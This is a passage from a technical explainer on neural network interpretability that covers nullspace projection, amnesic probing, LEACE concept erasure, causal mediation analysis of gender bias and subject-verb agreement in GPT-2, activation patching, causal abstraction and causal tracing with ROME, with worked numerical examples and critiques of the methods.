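Ablating single units does little if a property corresponds to a direction that runs across hundreds of neurons. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way to delete such directions. Their main concern was fairness, for example preventing a system that classifies biographies by profession from relying on gender. The method has four steps:

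1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property. Its weights form a matrix $W$.
2. Find the null space of $W$, which contains every vector $x$ with $Wx = 0$. The classifier gives all these vectors the same scores, so it can't tell them apart.
3. Replace each hidden state with the closest point in the null space.
4. Train a new classifier on the results and repeat, until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common class.

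For a property with two values, the classifier needs only one row of weights, $w$, and the projection in step 3 is

$$Px = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose four nouns have hidden states of two numbers each. The linear classifier that separates the plurals from the singulars by the widest margin has $w = (1, 1)$. It gives both plurals a score of 4 and both singulars −4. For *keys*, the projection is $(3, 1) - \frac{4}{2}(1, 1) = (1, -1)$.

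| Noun | Hidden state | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| *keys* | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| *boys* | (4, 0) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| *key* | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| *boy* | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |

After one projection, the original classifier gives every noun a score of zero. A new classifier can still get three of the four right, because only *keys* and *boy* are now at the same point. The second round removes the remaining direction, so nothing distinguishes the nouns any more. In BERT, two rounds would leave 766 of the 768 dimensions.

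Ravfogel and colleagues tried the method on vectors for words with strong male or female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two groups apart fell from 100% to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between *he* and *she*, left it at 80.7%. But a classifier with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds.

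### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and two colleagues used this projection to test whether BERT relies on six linguistic properties. They deleted each property from the last layer of the smaller BERT and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Deleting any large part of a hidden state may harm predictions, so as a control they removed an equal number of random directions.

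The table gives the results in per cent for words that BERT could see in its input. BERT predicted 94% of these words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
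| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe finds but the output doesn't depend on. Probes predicted them with 83% to 85% accuracy, against about 59% for always choosing the more common answer, yet deleting this information did not make the model's predictions worse. It may still matter earlier in the network, because predictions got worse when the researchers hid the words and deleted phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

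Elazar and colleagues report no significant correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the damage caused by removing it ($p = 0.87$). I don't think this is strong evidence. The number of directions removed varied widely between properties, and the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.6 if one counts only the damage beyond that of the random control. With six properties, neither result is reliable. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

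BERT learned to predict hidden words, so the researchers repeated the test with each word replaced by the blank marker. Accuracy was 57.0% before removal, 33.3% after removing information about the 12 parts of speech, and 54.6% after removing random directions instead. Accuracy fell most on function words. It fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as *the*, but only from 47% to 35% on verbs. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from *and* to *rotate*.

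Hiding the words also changed which layers mattered. The damage at layer 11 that had seemed to contradict the idea of BERT as a pipeline occurred with visible words. With hidden words, deleting part-of-speech information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12. Part of the case against the pipeline therefore depends on whether BERT is predicting visible or hidden words.

### Too much removed, or too little

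A fall in accuracy does not prove that the model used the property, because the projection may delete other information too. For grammatical relations with masked words, accuracy was 4.67% after both the targeted and the random removal. The method had collected 820 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of BERT's hidden states, so neither removal left any information to compare.

Elazar and colleagues checked whether the projection had removed more than the intended property. They attached a short vector identifying each word's correct label and retrained the output layer, which should restore BERT's accuracy if only the property had been removed. For visible words, this restored accuracy for the 12 parts of speech, but for grammatical relations accuracy recovered only to 73.8%. Retraining alone can raise accuracy by a few points, so even a full recovery is not conclusive.

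A linear removal method can leave nonlinear traces of a property, and Ravfogel and colleagues recovered gender from such traces. BERT's later layers are nonlinear and may rebuild what the method removed. When researchers removed information about the parts of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. If predictions survive a removal, the model may therefore have restored the information and used it.

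### The smallest sufficient edit

The more directions a method deletes, the more unrelated information it is likely to destroy. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between two groups' average vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection. The single projection also changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours.

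Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explained why one step can be enough. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean vector. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Equal means are sufficient because, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing every vector with the mean of its class never raises the average loss. If the means are all equal, the predictor then receives the same vector every time, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

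LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means equal while moving the hidden states as little as possible on average. With two classes, its formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two class means, $\mu$ is the overall mean, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the hidden states vary together.

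For the four nouns above, $\delta = (5, 3)$ and $\mu = (1, -1)$. The formula moves each plural back by half of $\delta$ and each singular forward by the same amount. *Keys* and *key* both end up at (0.5, −0.5), and *boys* and *boy* at (1.5, −1.5). This removes the number distinction but keeps the difference between the two nouns, whereas nullspace projection removed both.

This answers the objection about unnecessary damage well. Because later layers can rebuild an erased property, Belrose and colleagues apply the formula to each layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. The guarantee still covers only linear predictors. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes an eraser that uses the gradients of a nonlinear classifier instead.

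The guarantee has a limit even for linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, points out that a linear score can still rank examples by class better than chance when the class means are equal. Suppose that after erasure three singular nouns score 0, 0 and 3 on some direction, and three plural nouns all score 1. Both means are 1, but a plural outranks a singular in six of the nine possible pairs, and a threshold at 0.5 would classify five of the six nouns correctly. Ordinary training on a convex loss would not find that threshold, but a later layer of the network might respond to the difference between the two sets of scores.

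No eraser can separate a property from everything that correlates with it. If plural nouns in the data name objects more often than people, equalising the means for number also removes some information about whether a noun names an object or a person. Erasure also creates hidden states that ordinary text may never produce, such as one halfway between the states for *keys* and *key*. To test whether the verb depends on the noun's number, a researcher can avoid such states by replacing the value for *keys* with the one the network would have computed for *key*.

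## What is causal mediation analysis, and what did it find in GPT-2?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a particular intermediate step. It comes from statistics and epidemiology, where the cause is typically a treatment. In a neural network, the cause is a change to the input, and the intermediate step is an internal component such as a neuron. NLP researchers adopted the definitions in Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

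### The drug, the headache and the aspirin

One of Pearl's examples is a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore influences recovery both directly and through aspirin, which is the mediator. Pearl defines these effects:

- The total effect is the change in recovery when patients receive the drug and take aspirin as they normally would.
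- The natural direct effect is the change when patients receive the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when patients do not receive the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

If $x$ stands for treatment, $x^*$ for no treatment, $Y$ for recovery and $Z$ for aspirin intake, the averages over all patients are

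$$\mathrm{TE} = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\mathrm{NDE} = E[Y_{x, Z_{x^*}}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$
$$\mathrm{NIE} = E[Y_{x^*, Z_x}] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients take aspirin if and only if they receive the drug, and that they recover at these rates:

| | No aspirin | Aspirin |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 30% | 40% |
| Drug | 50% | 90% |

The total effect is 60 percentage points, since the recovery rate rises from 30% to 90%. The direct effect is 20 points and the indirect effect is 10. The remaining 30 points arise only when a patient takes both, so neither effect includes them. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. If only 60% of the patients who took both had recovered, there would be no interaction, and the total effect would be 30 points, the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

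Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's aspirin intake is what it would be in ordinary life. To measure a controlled direct effect, we instead fix the same aspirin dose for everyone, which blocks the route through aspirin. The size of this effect depends on the dose. In the table, it is 20 points without aspirin and 50 points with it. There is no controlled indirect effect, because there is nothing we could fix to block the direct route.

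### Why a network is easier to test than a patient

To measure the natural indirect effect on an untreated patient, a doctor needs to know how much aspirin the patient would have taken if given the drug. The doctor can only find out by giving the patient the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Clinical trials therefore can't generally measure natural effects without further assumptions, and much of Pearl's paper is about which assumptions are sufficient.

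A network can process the same sentence any number of times, and no run affects the next. A researcher can also record a neuron's value for one sentence and insert it while the network processes another. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took advantage of this to study language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their experiments, a sentence corresponds to the patient, a changed word to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin. Zhao and Hastie had used mediation analysis to interpret simpler models in 2019, but had not measured natural indirect effects.

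The paper belongs to the NLP line of work in both subject and authorship. Yonatan Belinkov, who co-wrote it, had worked on probing since 2016. Mueller and colleagues credit the paper with popularising causal interpretability more widely.

### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, the 2019 successor to GPT. For each prompt $u$, they divided the probability of the pronoun that goes against a stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

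$$y(u) = \frac{p(\textit{he} \mid u)}{p(\textit{she} \mid u)}$$

After *The nurse said that*, the model gave *he* a probability of 3.1% and *she* 22.4%, so $y$ was about 0.14. A model with no preference would have a ratio of 1. The researchers then replaced *nurse* with *man*, which determines the gender by definition. The probabilities became 31.5% for *he* and 2.4% for *she*, and $y$ rose to about 13.1. They expressed the total effect as a proportional change:

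$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{y_{\text{man}}}{y_{\text{nurse}}} - 1 = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

For professions that people associate with men, such as *doctor*, they swapped the two pronouns in the ratio and replaced the profession with *woman*.

The total effect of 92.6 reflects both the model's bias about nurses and the ordinary use of *he* for a man, which the model has also learned. A model without any stereotype about nurses would have $y = 1$ for the original sentence, but if its $y$ with *man* were still $13.1$, its total effect would be $13.1/1 - 1 = 12.1$.

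### Effects through a neuron or a head

To measure the natural indirect effect through one neuron, the researchers used the hidden state of the profession word:

1. Run GPT-2 on *The nurse said that* and compute $y$.
2. Run it on *The man said that* and save the neuron's value at *man*.
3. Run it on *The nurse said that* again, but give the same neuron at *nurse* the saved value. The later layers continue from there.
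4. Divide the new $y$ by the original one and subtract 1.

If the neuron's new value raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for instance, its indirect effect would be 0.5. The natural direct effect reverses the roles. GPT-2 processes *The man said that*, while the neuron keeps its value from *The nurse said that*. With $z$ for the mediator, the average effects over all prompts are

$$\mathrm{NIE} = E_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{nurse},\, z_{\text{man}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right], \qquad \mathrm{NDE} = E_u\left[\frac{y_{\text{man},\, z_{\text{nurse}}}(u)}{y_{\text{nurse}}(u)} - 1\right]$$

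where *nurse* and *man* stand for any profession and its replacement.

For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as *The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she*. The continuation *was caring* is plausible if *she* is the nurse, while *was screaming* is more plausible if *she* is the farmer. The ratio $y$ was the probability of *was screaming* divided by that of *was caring*, and they changed the input by replacing *she* with *he*. The formulas for the two effects are the same as for neurons, with a head's attention weights as the mediator $z$.

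The researchers replaced only these weights, not the head's output. At the pronoun's position $i$, the altered head produces

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{\text{he}}\, v_j^{\text{she}}$$

so it attends to each word as it would in the sentence with *he*, but copies the value vectors from the sentence with *she*. GPT-2's mask prevents earlier words from drawing on the pronoun, so their value vectors are the same in both sentences. Only the pronoun's own value vector differs. The test therefore captures a head that looks at the farmer instead of the nurse, but misses one that copies the gender of the pronoun itself.

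### Datasets and total effects

For the neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 169 professions with 17 sentence openings, such as *The nurse cried because*, to make 2,873 prompts. For the attention heads, they used 160 suitable sentences from the main part of Winobias and 44 from Winogender, two existing tests of gender bias. The last column of the table sums the indirect effects of all the neurons, each measured separately.

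| GPT-2 version | Parameters (millions) | Heads | Total effect, Winobias | Total effect, Winogender | Total effect, professions | Sum of neuron effects, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | 82 | 72 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 | 144 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 | 384 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 | 720 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 | 1,200 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

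In a small GPT-2 with random weights, the total effect for professions was only 0.12, so the model must have learned these associations from its training text. The effects also correlated moderately with people's ratings of how stereotypically male or female each profession is (0.35 to 0.45, on a logarithmic scale).

The Winobias and Winogender figures exclude sentences whose total effect was negative or in the lowest quarter of the positive values. For GPT-2 small, that left 87 of the 160 Winobias sentences. With all 160, the total effect was 0.115 instead of 0.249.

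Vig and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because they imitate their training text more accurately. But on WinoBias, changing *she* to *he* can affect the model's predictions only if the model connects the pronoun with one of the two people. A small model that doesn't make this connection will have a total effect near zero without being any fairer, so the increase in total effect with size may partly reflect better comprehension.

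### Ten heads out of 144

In GPT-2 small, a few heads in the middle layers had much larger indirect effects than the others. To find out how many heads were enough to match the effect of changing all 144 together, the researchers started with the head that had the largest effect and repeatedly added whichever head increased the joint effect most. Ten heads were enough, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. In the distilled, medium and large versions, 6% to 8% of the heads were enough on Winobias.

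Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the total for all heads includes influences that partly cancel out. The selection procedure, by contrast, favours heads whose influences have the same direction.

Among the heads with the largest effects, head 10 in layer 5 attended to the person who fits the stereotype for the pronoun, head 8 in the same layer attended to the words after that person, and head 6 in layer 4 attended to the other person. In 2019, Vig had already linked head 10 to coreference by inspecting its attention patterns, and the intervention provided causal evidence for that interpretation.

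### Do neurons reinforce each other?

In GPT-2 small, changing 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and 57% of that 4% were in layers 0 and 1. This is less surprising than the result for heads, because changing layer 0 alone must reproduce the total effect exactly. Layer 0 is the word's initial vector, so replacing its 768 numbers turns *nurse* into *man*. Those 768 are 7.7% of the profession word's 9,984 neurons, counting layer 0 and the 12 layers above it.

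Changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3, while their separate effects summed to 4.0. Vig and colleagues inferred that neurons amplify one another's effects. The gap may also come from the choice of metric, because the effects are proportional changes in a ratio, which multiply rather than add. If 100 neurons each multiplied $y$ by 1.048, regardless of what the others did, each would have an indirect effect of 0.048, and these would sum to 4.8. Together, they would multiply $y$ by $1.048^{100} \approx 109$, an effect of about 108.

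This invented network produces nearly the same gap as GPT-2 small, although its neurons act independently on the logarithm of $y$. That is a natural scale for a model that computes probabilities with a softmax, because

$$\log y = s_{\textit{he}} - s_{\textit{she}}$$

where $s$ is the score the model gives each word before the softmax. The comparison of 4.0 with 112.3 is therefore weak evidence of synergy.

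Adding up separate effects also counts some information more than once. In the distilled version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found that neurons at the same index in successive layers had similar effects. They attributed this partly to residual connections, which carry each value forward from layer to layer.

For heads, the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. Vig and colleagues took this to mean that heads work largely independently. The total effects on Winobias are also much smaller, and adding small changes gives nearly the same result as multiplying them. For example, two 5% increases multiply to 10.25%, close to their sum of 10%.

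### When the direct and indirect effects add up

In the drug example, interaction accounted for half of the total effect. But for GPT-2's attention heads, the total effect was close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, both for individual heads and for all heads together. Vig and colleagues had expected interaction here too, because the network is highly nonlinear. In every version of GPT-2 except the distilled one, the indirect effect through all heads was larger than the direct effect.

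The sum is exact if changing the mediator has the same effect in both sentences:

$$y_{\text{he}} - y_{\text{he},\, z_{\text{she}}} = y_{\text{she},\, z_{\text{he}}} - y_{\text{she}}$$

The left side is the mediator's contribution in the sentence with *he*, and the right side is its contribution in the sentence with *she*. Adding $y_{\text{he},\, z_{\text{she}}} - y_{\text{she}}$ to both sides gives

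$$y_{\text{he}} - y_{\text{she}} = (y_{\text{he},\, z_{\text{she}}} - y_{\text{she}}) + (y_{\text{she},\, z_{\text{he}}} - y_{\text{she}})$$

Dividing the three terms by $y_{\text{she}}$ and averaging over the sentences gives the total, direct and indirect effects. The drug example violates the condition because aspirin adds 40 points with the drug but only 10 without it.

Vig and colleagues checked the condition for every head and every Winobias sentence. A line fitted to its two sides had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, but explained only 78% of the variance. The condition therefore holds on average, with considerable exceptions.

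Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why it holds at all. The residual stream always provides a route around any component, so changing the input changes both the component and what bypasses it. If $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ are these two changes, the interaction between them satisfies

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \lVert \delta_M \rVert \, \lVert \delta_B \rVert \, \max \lVert \nabla^2 \Psi \rVert$$

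where $\Psi$ is the function that the rest of the network computes, and the last factor measures how sharply it curves. In a linear network, that factor is zero. In GPT-2 it isn't, but swapping *she* for *he* is a small edit, which keeps $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ small.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* also tests how much interactions change the ranking of heads. Without interaction, inserting the *he* value into the *she* sentence shows the same contribution as the reverse, so both directions should rank the heads alike. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, but only 0.603 for gender bias. Small interactions may be enough to reorder the heads because most have little effect, but a ranking from one direction alone is still unreliable.

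### Other models and other metrics

Vig and colleagues repeated the attention-head experiments on Transformer-XL and XLNet, which can also continue a text from left to right. As in GPT-2, a few heads accounted for most of the effect, and the direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total. The results for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, which learn to fill in hidden words, agreed less well with these findings.

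These masked models have no obvious way to assign a probability to a two-word continuation such as *was caring*. A researcher can hide both words while predicting the first or leave the second visible, and can include or omit the special tokens that normally surround a text. Vig and colleagues tried six scoring schemes. In the larger BERT, the effects were concentrated in a few heads under one scheme but not under another, and the total effect on Winobias ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The researchers suspected that scoring might have caused the disagreement with GPT-2.

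The choice of metric also matters within GPT-2. Besides the proportional change in $y$, they tried three other metrics, including the total variation distance, which here equals the absolute change in either candidate's probability because the two probabilities sum to one. Effects were concentrated in relatively few components under every metric, but the increase in total effect with model size was less robust. From the distilled version to XL, the total effect on Winobias grew almost ninefold by the original metric but only from 0.36 to 0.46 by total variation distance. On Winogender, total variation distance showed no clear trend.

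### Subject-verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to the question that Linzen and colleagues had asked in 2016. Linzen and Belinkov were both among the authors, and the sentence templates came from Lakretz and colleagues' study of LSTMs. They tested six sentence structures with 300 prompts each:

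| Structure | Example | Subject next to verb? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | *The athlete confuses* | Yes |
| Within a relative clause | *The friend that the lawyers like* | Yes |
| Across one adverb | *The kids gently admire* | No |
| Across two adverbs | *The father openly and deliberately avoids* | No |
| Across a prepositional phrase | *The mother behind the cars approves* | No |
| Across a relative clause | *The farmer that the parents love confuses* | No |

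They changed the subject's number, for example from *author* to *authors*, and defined $y$ as the probability of the originally wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. Once the subject changes, the form that was wrong becomes right. The total effect for a verb is therefore

$$\mathrm{TE} = \frac{1}{y(u_{\text{singular}})\; y(u_{\text{plural}})} - 1$$

where each $y$ now has the wrong form for that subject on top. If a model considers the right form 40 times as likely as the wrong one for both subjects, the total effect is $40 \times 40 - 1 = 1{,}599$.

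GPT-2's total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject, while models with random weights had effects near zero. Adverbs between the subject and verb increased the effects, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which contain another noun, reduced them. Larger models did not consistently have larger effects. In every structure, GPT-2 favored the correct verb form more strongly for plural subjects than for singular ones.

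Finlayson and colleagues then measured the indirect effects of individual neurons and averaged the top 5% in each layer. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects kept rising towards the highest layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked at layer 0 and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when subject and verb are adjacent. Transformer-XL behaved similarly, but XLNet had one pattern for all structures.

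The two patterns may have a simpler explanation if the researchers changed neurons at the position of the swapped word, as Vig and colleagues had done. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the hidden state of the last token. In *The athlete confuses*, the last token before the verb is the subject, so even the top layer at that position directly affects the choice of verb. In *The kids gently admire*, the last token before the verb is *gently*, and information about *kids* has to reach it through attention. No attention step follows the top layer's neurons, so the effect of changing them at *kids* must be zero whether or not GPT-2 has a separate mechanism. The two patterns are therefore good evidence of where information is still useful, but weaker evidence of two mechanisms.

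In layer 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 24, syntactic structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share more of their most influential neurons. XLNet shared fewer neurons across structures than the other models did, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism for all of them.

The results for attention heads were inconclusive. For most structures, positive and negative effects were about equally common and nearly cancelled out, so Finlayson and colleagues thought they might be noise. If the researchers replaced attention weights, as in the gender experiments, a null result is unsurprising, because a head may attend to the subject whether it is *author* or *authors* and copy a different value in each case. According to *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), how far grammatical constructions share attention heads is still largely unexplored.

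### Effects that single-component tests miss

An indirect effect depends on which two inputs are compared. A neuron that GPT-2 needs to produce any pronoun after *said that* may have the same value for *nurse* and *man*. Its indirect effect would then be zero, even though removing it could ruin the prediction. When Vig and colleagues instead replaced the profession with *person* and measured the probability of *they*, the effects were much smaller and more evenly spread across layers. The researchers could not tell whether GPT-2 was using *they* for one person or several.

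Testing components separately can also hide their importance when one can replace another. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's would have broken it anyway, so Suzy's throw made no difference to the outcome even though it was the cause. The paper still uses subject-verb agreement as one of its five test tasks.

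When GPT-2 must complete a sentence with the right one of two names, its primary heads copy the name, and backup heads take over if researchers disable the primary ones. The usual test gave the backup heads an indirect effect of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. *Slaying the Hydra* holds some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. With this change, the primary heads had an effect of 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

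Vig and colleagues tested heads in groups, but they added one head at a time, so they would miss two heads that matter only in combination. Checking every combination is impossible, since 144 heads form $2^{144}$ possible groups, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

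## Is activation patching the same method as causal mediation analysis?

In its basic form, activation patching is the part of causal mediation analysis that measures the natural indirect effect. To patch an activation, a researcher copies it from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Vig and colleagues did this when they gave a neuron at *nurse* the value it has at *man*. Some variants of the procedure measure things that Pearl's definitions don't cover.

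### The same calculation

Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the changed input, and $z$ an internal component such as an attention head. The component's value when the network processes $x$ is $z(x)$. The measured output is $m(x, z)$ when the network processes $x$ and the component has the value $z$. Patching takes three runs:

1. Run the network on $x'$ and save $z(x')$.
2. Run it on $x$ and record $m(x, z(x))$.
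3. Run it on $x$ again, insert $z(x')$, and record $m(x, z(x'))$.

The effect of the patch is

$$m(x, z(x')) - m(x, z(x))$$

This expression matches Pearl's definition of the natural indirect effect, because the input stays the same and only the mediator takes the value it would have under the changed input. Vig and colleagues also divided the difference by the original output, which changes the unit but not the method.

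A researcher can also patch in the other direction, by copying the original value into the run on the changed input. The resulting loss is the total effect minus the natural direct effect:

$$m(x', z(x')) - m(x', z(x)) = \mathrm{TE} - \mathrm{NDE}$$

Suppose a model has to continue *The key to the cabinet*, and the changed input is *The keys to the cabinet*. The metric is the logit difference, which here is the model's pre-softmax score for *are* minus its pre-softmax score for *is*. The table gives invented values for one attention head.

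| Input | Head's output from the *key* run | Head's output from the *keys* run |
|---|---|---|
| *The key to the cabinet* | −3 | 1 |
| *The keys to the cabinet* | −1 | 4 |

The logit difference is −3 in the *key* run and 4 in the *keys* run, so the total effect is 7. Copying the head's *keys* output into the *key* run raises the difference to 1, so the natural indirect effect is 4. Copying its *key* output into the *keys* run lowers the difference to −1, a loss of 5. This loss equals the total effect minus the natural direct effect, which is 2 (from −3 to −1). The head accounts for 57% of the total effect in the first direction and 71% in the second.

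Mueller and colleagues use "indirect effect" more broadly, to include the effect of replacing a component's value with zero or an average. Those replacements are ablations, and they don't measure a natural indirect effect, because the component may never take such a value on a real input.

### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, used the same operation in the same year as Vig and colleagues, but to find out whether BERT uses a particular algorithm to decide if one sentence entails another. The two sentences in each of their examples differ in one word, such as *trees* and *elms*. The algorithm first determines which word is more general, then reverses the result if the sentences contain *not*. For example, *They are not planting trees* entails *They are not planting elms*,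 but the entailment would fail without *not*.

If BERT follows this algorithm, some hidden state should contain the relation between the two words, and later layers should use it. The researchers tested this with what they called an interchange intervention, replacing a hidden state with the corresponding one from another example, such as one with *pugs* and *dogs*, where the more specific word comes first. BERT's answer for the planting example should then change from "entailment" to "neutral".

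Probes predicted the relation with high accuracy and selectivity from 34 of 36 hidden states. The researchers picked the most promising state, at layer 3, and made about 7 million swaps there, one for every pair of examples. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had affected the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below $10^{-8}$.

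Seven million pairs correspond to about 2,700 examples, so the largest group is less than 4% of the data. This is a large contrast with the probes, although the figure is a lower bound because the search was not exhaustive and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts modeled this work on a study by Hupkes and colleagues, who used probes to find out how recurrent networks do arithmetic. Interchange interventions add the causal test that study lacked. Geiger, Richardson and Potts credit Thomas Icard with the insight that an algorithm can be treated as a causal model, and they cite Vig and colleagues on the limits of probes. The citations suggest that two groups in NLP, both drawing on Pearl's work, reached the same operation separately.

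### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed the swaps into a general method, which they illustrate with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location $L$, and then adds $z$. On the input (1, 2, 3) the algorithm gives 6. If its intermediate sum came from the input (4, 5, 6) instead, it would give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The network passes the test if it also gives 12 when its activation at $L$ comes from a run on (4, 5, 6). In general, for all inputs $a$ and $a'$,

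$$C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

where $C$ is the algorithm, $S$ is its intermediate sum, $N$ is the network, and the arrow marks a value taken from the run on $a'$. If this holds for every variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that responds to interventions in the same way.

Causal abstraction uses the same patch as mediation analysis but has a stricter criterion, because the output must change to the value the hypothesis predicts. If the network's answer rose from 6 to 9, the activation at $L$ would have an indirect effect of 3, which is the size of the change, but the result would contradict the hypothesis, which predicts a different answer.

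Geiger and colleagues applied the method to sentence pairs with several quantifiers and negations, such as *every baker eats no bread*. A BERT-based model classified 88.5% of the test pairs correctly, and an LSTM classified 46.3% correctly. For each step of a hypothesised algorithm, they tried all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial group of examples for almost every step, and the LSTM matched it on much smaller groups.

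One step compares the objects of the two sentences without their quantifiers, such as *odd idea* and *idea*. The best match for this step was a hidden state in BERT's fourth layer. Probes found the same information at nearly every position tested, and scoring them by selectivity instead of accuracy made no qualitative difference.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They called their version causal tracing. It also takes three runs:

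1. In the clean run, the model processes *The Space Needle is in downtown*, and the researchers save all its hidden states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the initial vectors of *The Space Needle*. The noise has three times the standard deviation of those vectors, so the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the third run, they add the same noise but restore one hidden state to its clean value.

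The indirect effect of that hidden state $h$ is

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h}(\textit{Seattle}) - P_{*}(\textit{Seattle})$$

where the star marks the noise. This is a natural indirect effect in which the noisy sentence is the original input and the clean sentence is the changed one. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), a study of model editing, accordingly describes causal tracing as "essentially causal mediation analysis".

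Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring states just before the answer also had strong effects, as expected, but the effect at the subject was a new finding. At the subject's last token, restoring the contributions of the feed-forward networks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6.

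Meng and colleagues then restored a hidden state while keeping the outputs of the feed-forward networks at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. Blocking attention did not produce this difference between layers. They concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall properties of the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt.

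They tested this hypothesis by changing the model's weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats a matrix $W$ in one feed-forward network as a memory that turns a key vector, which stands for the subject, into a value vector, which stands for its properties. To make the key $k_*$ produce a new value $v_*$, ROME sets

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Multiplying this by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ records how keys vary in ordinary text and keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

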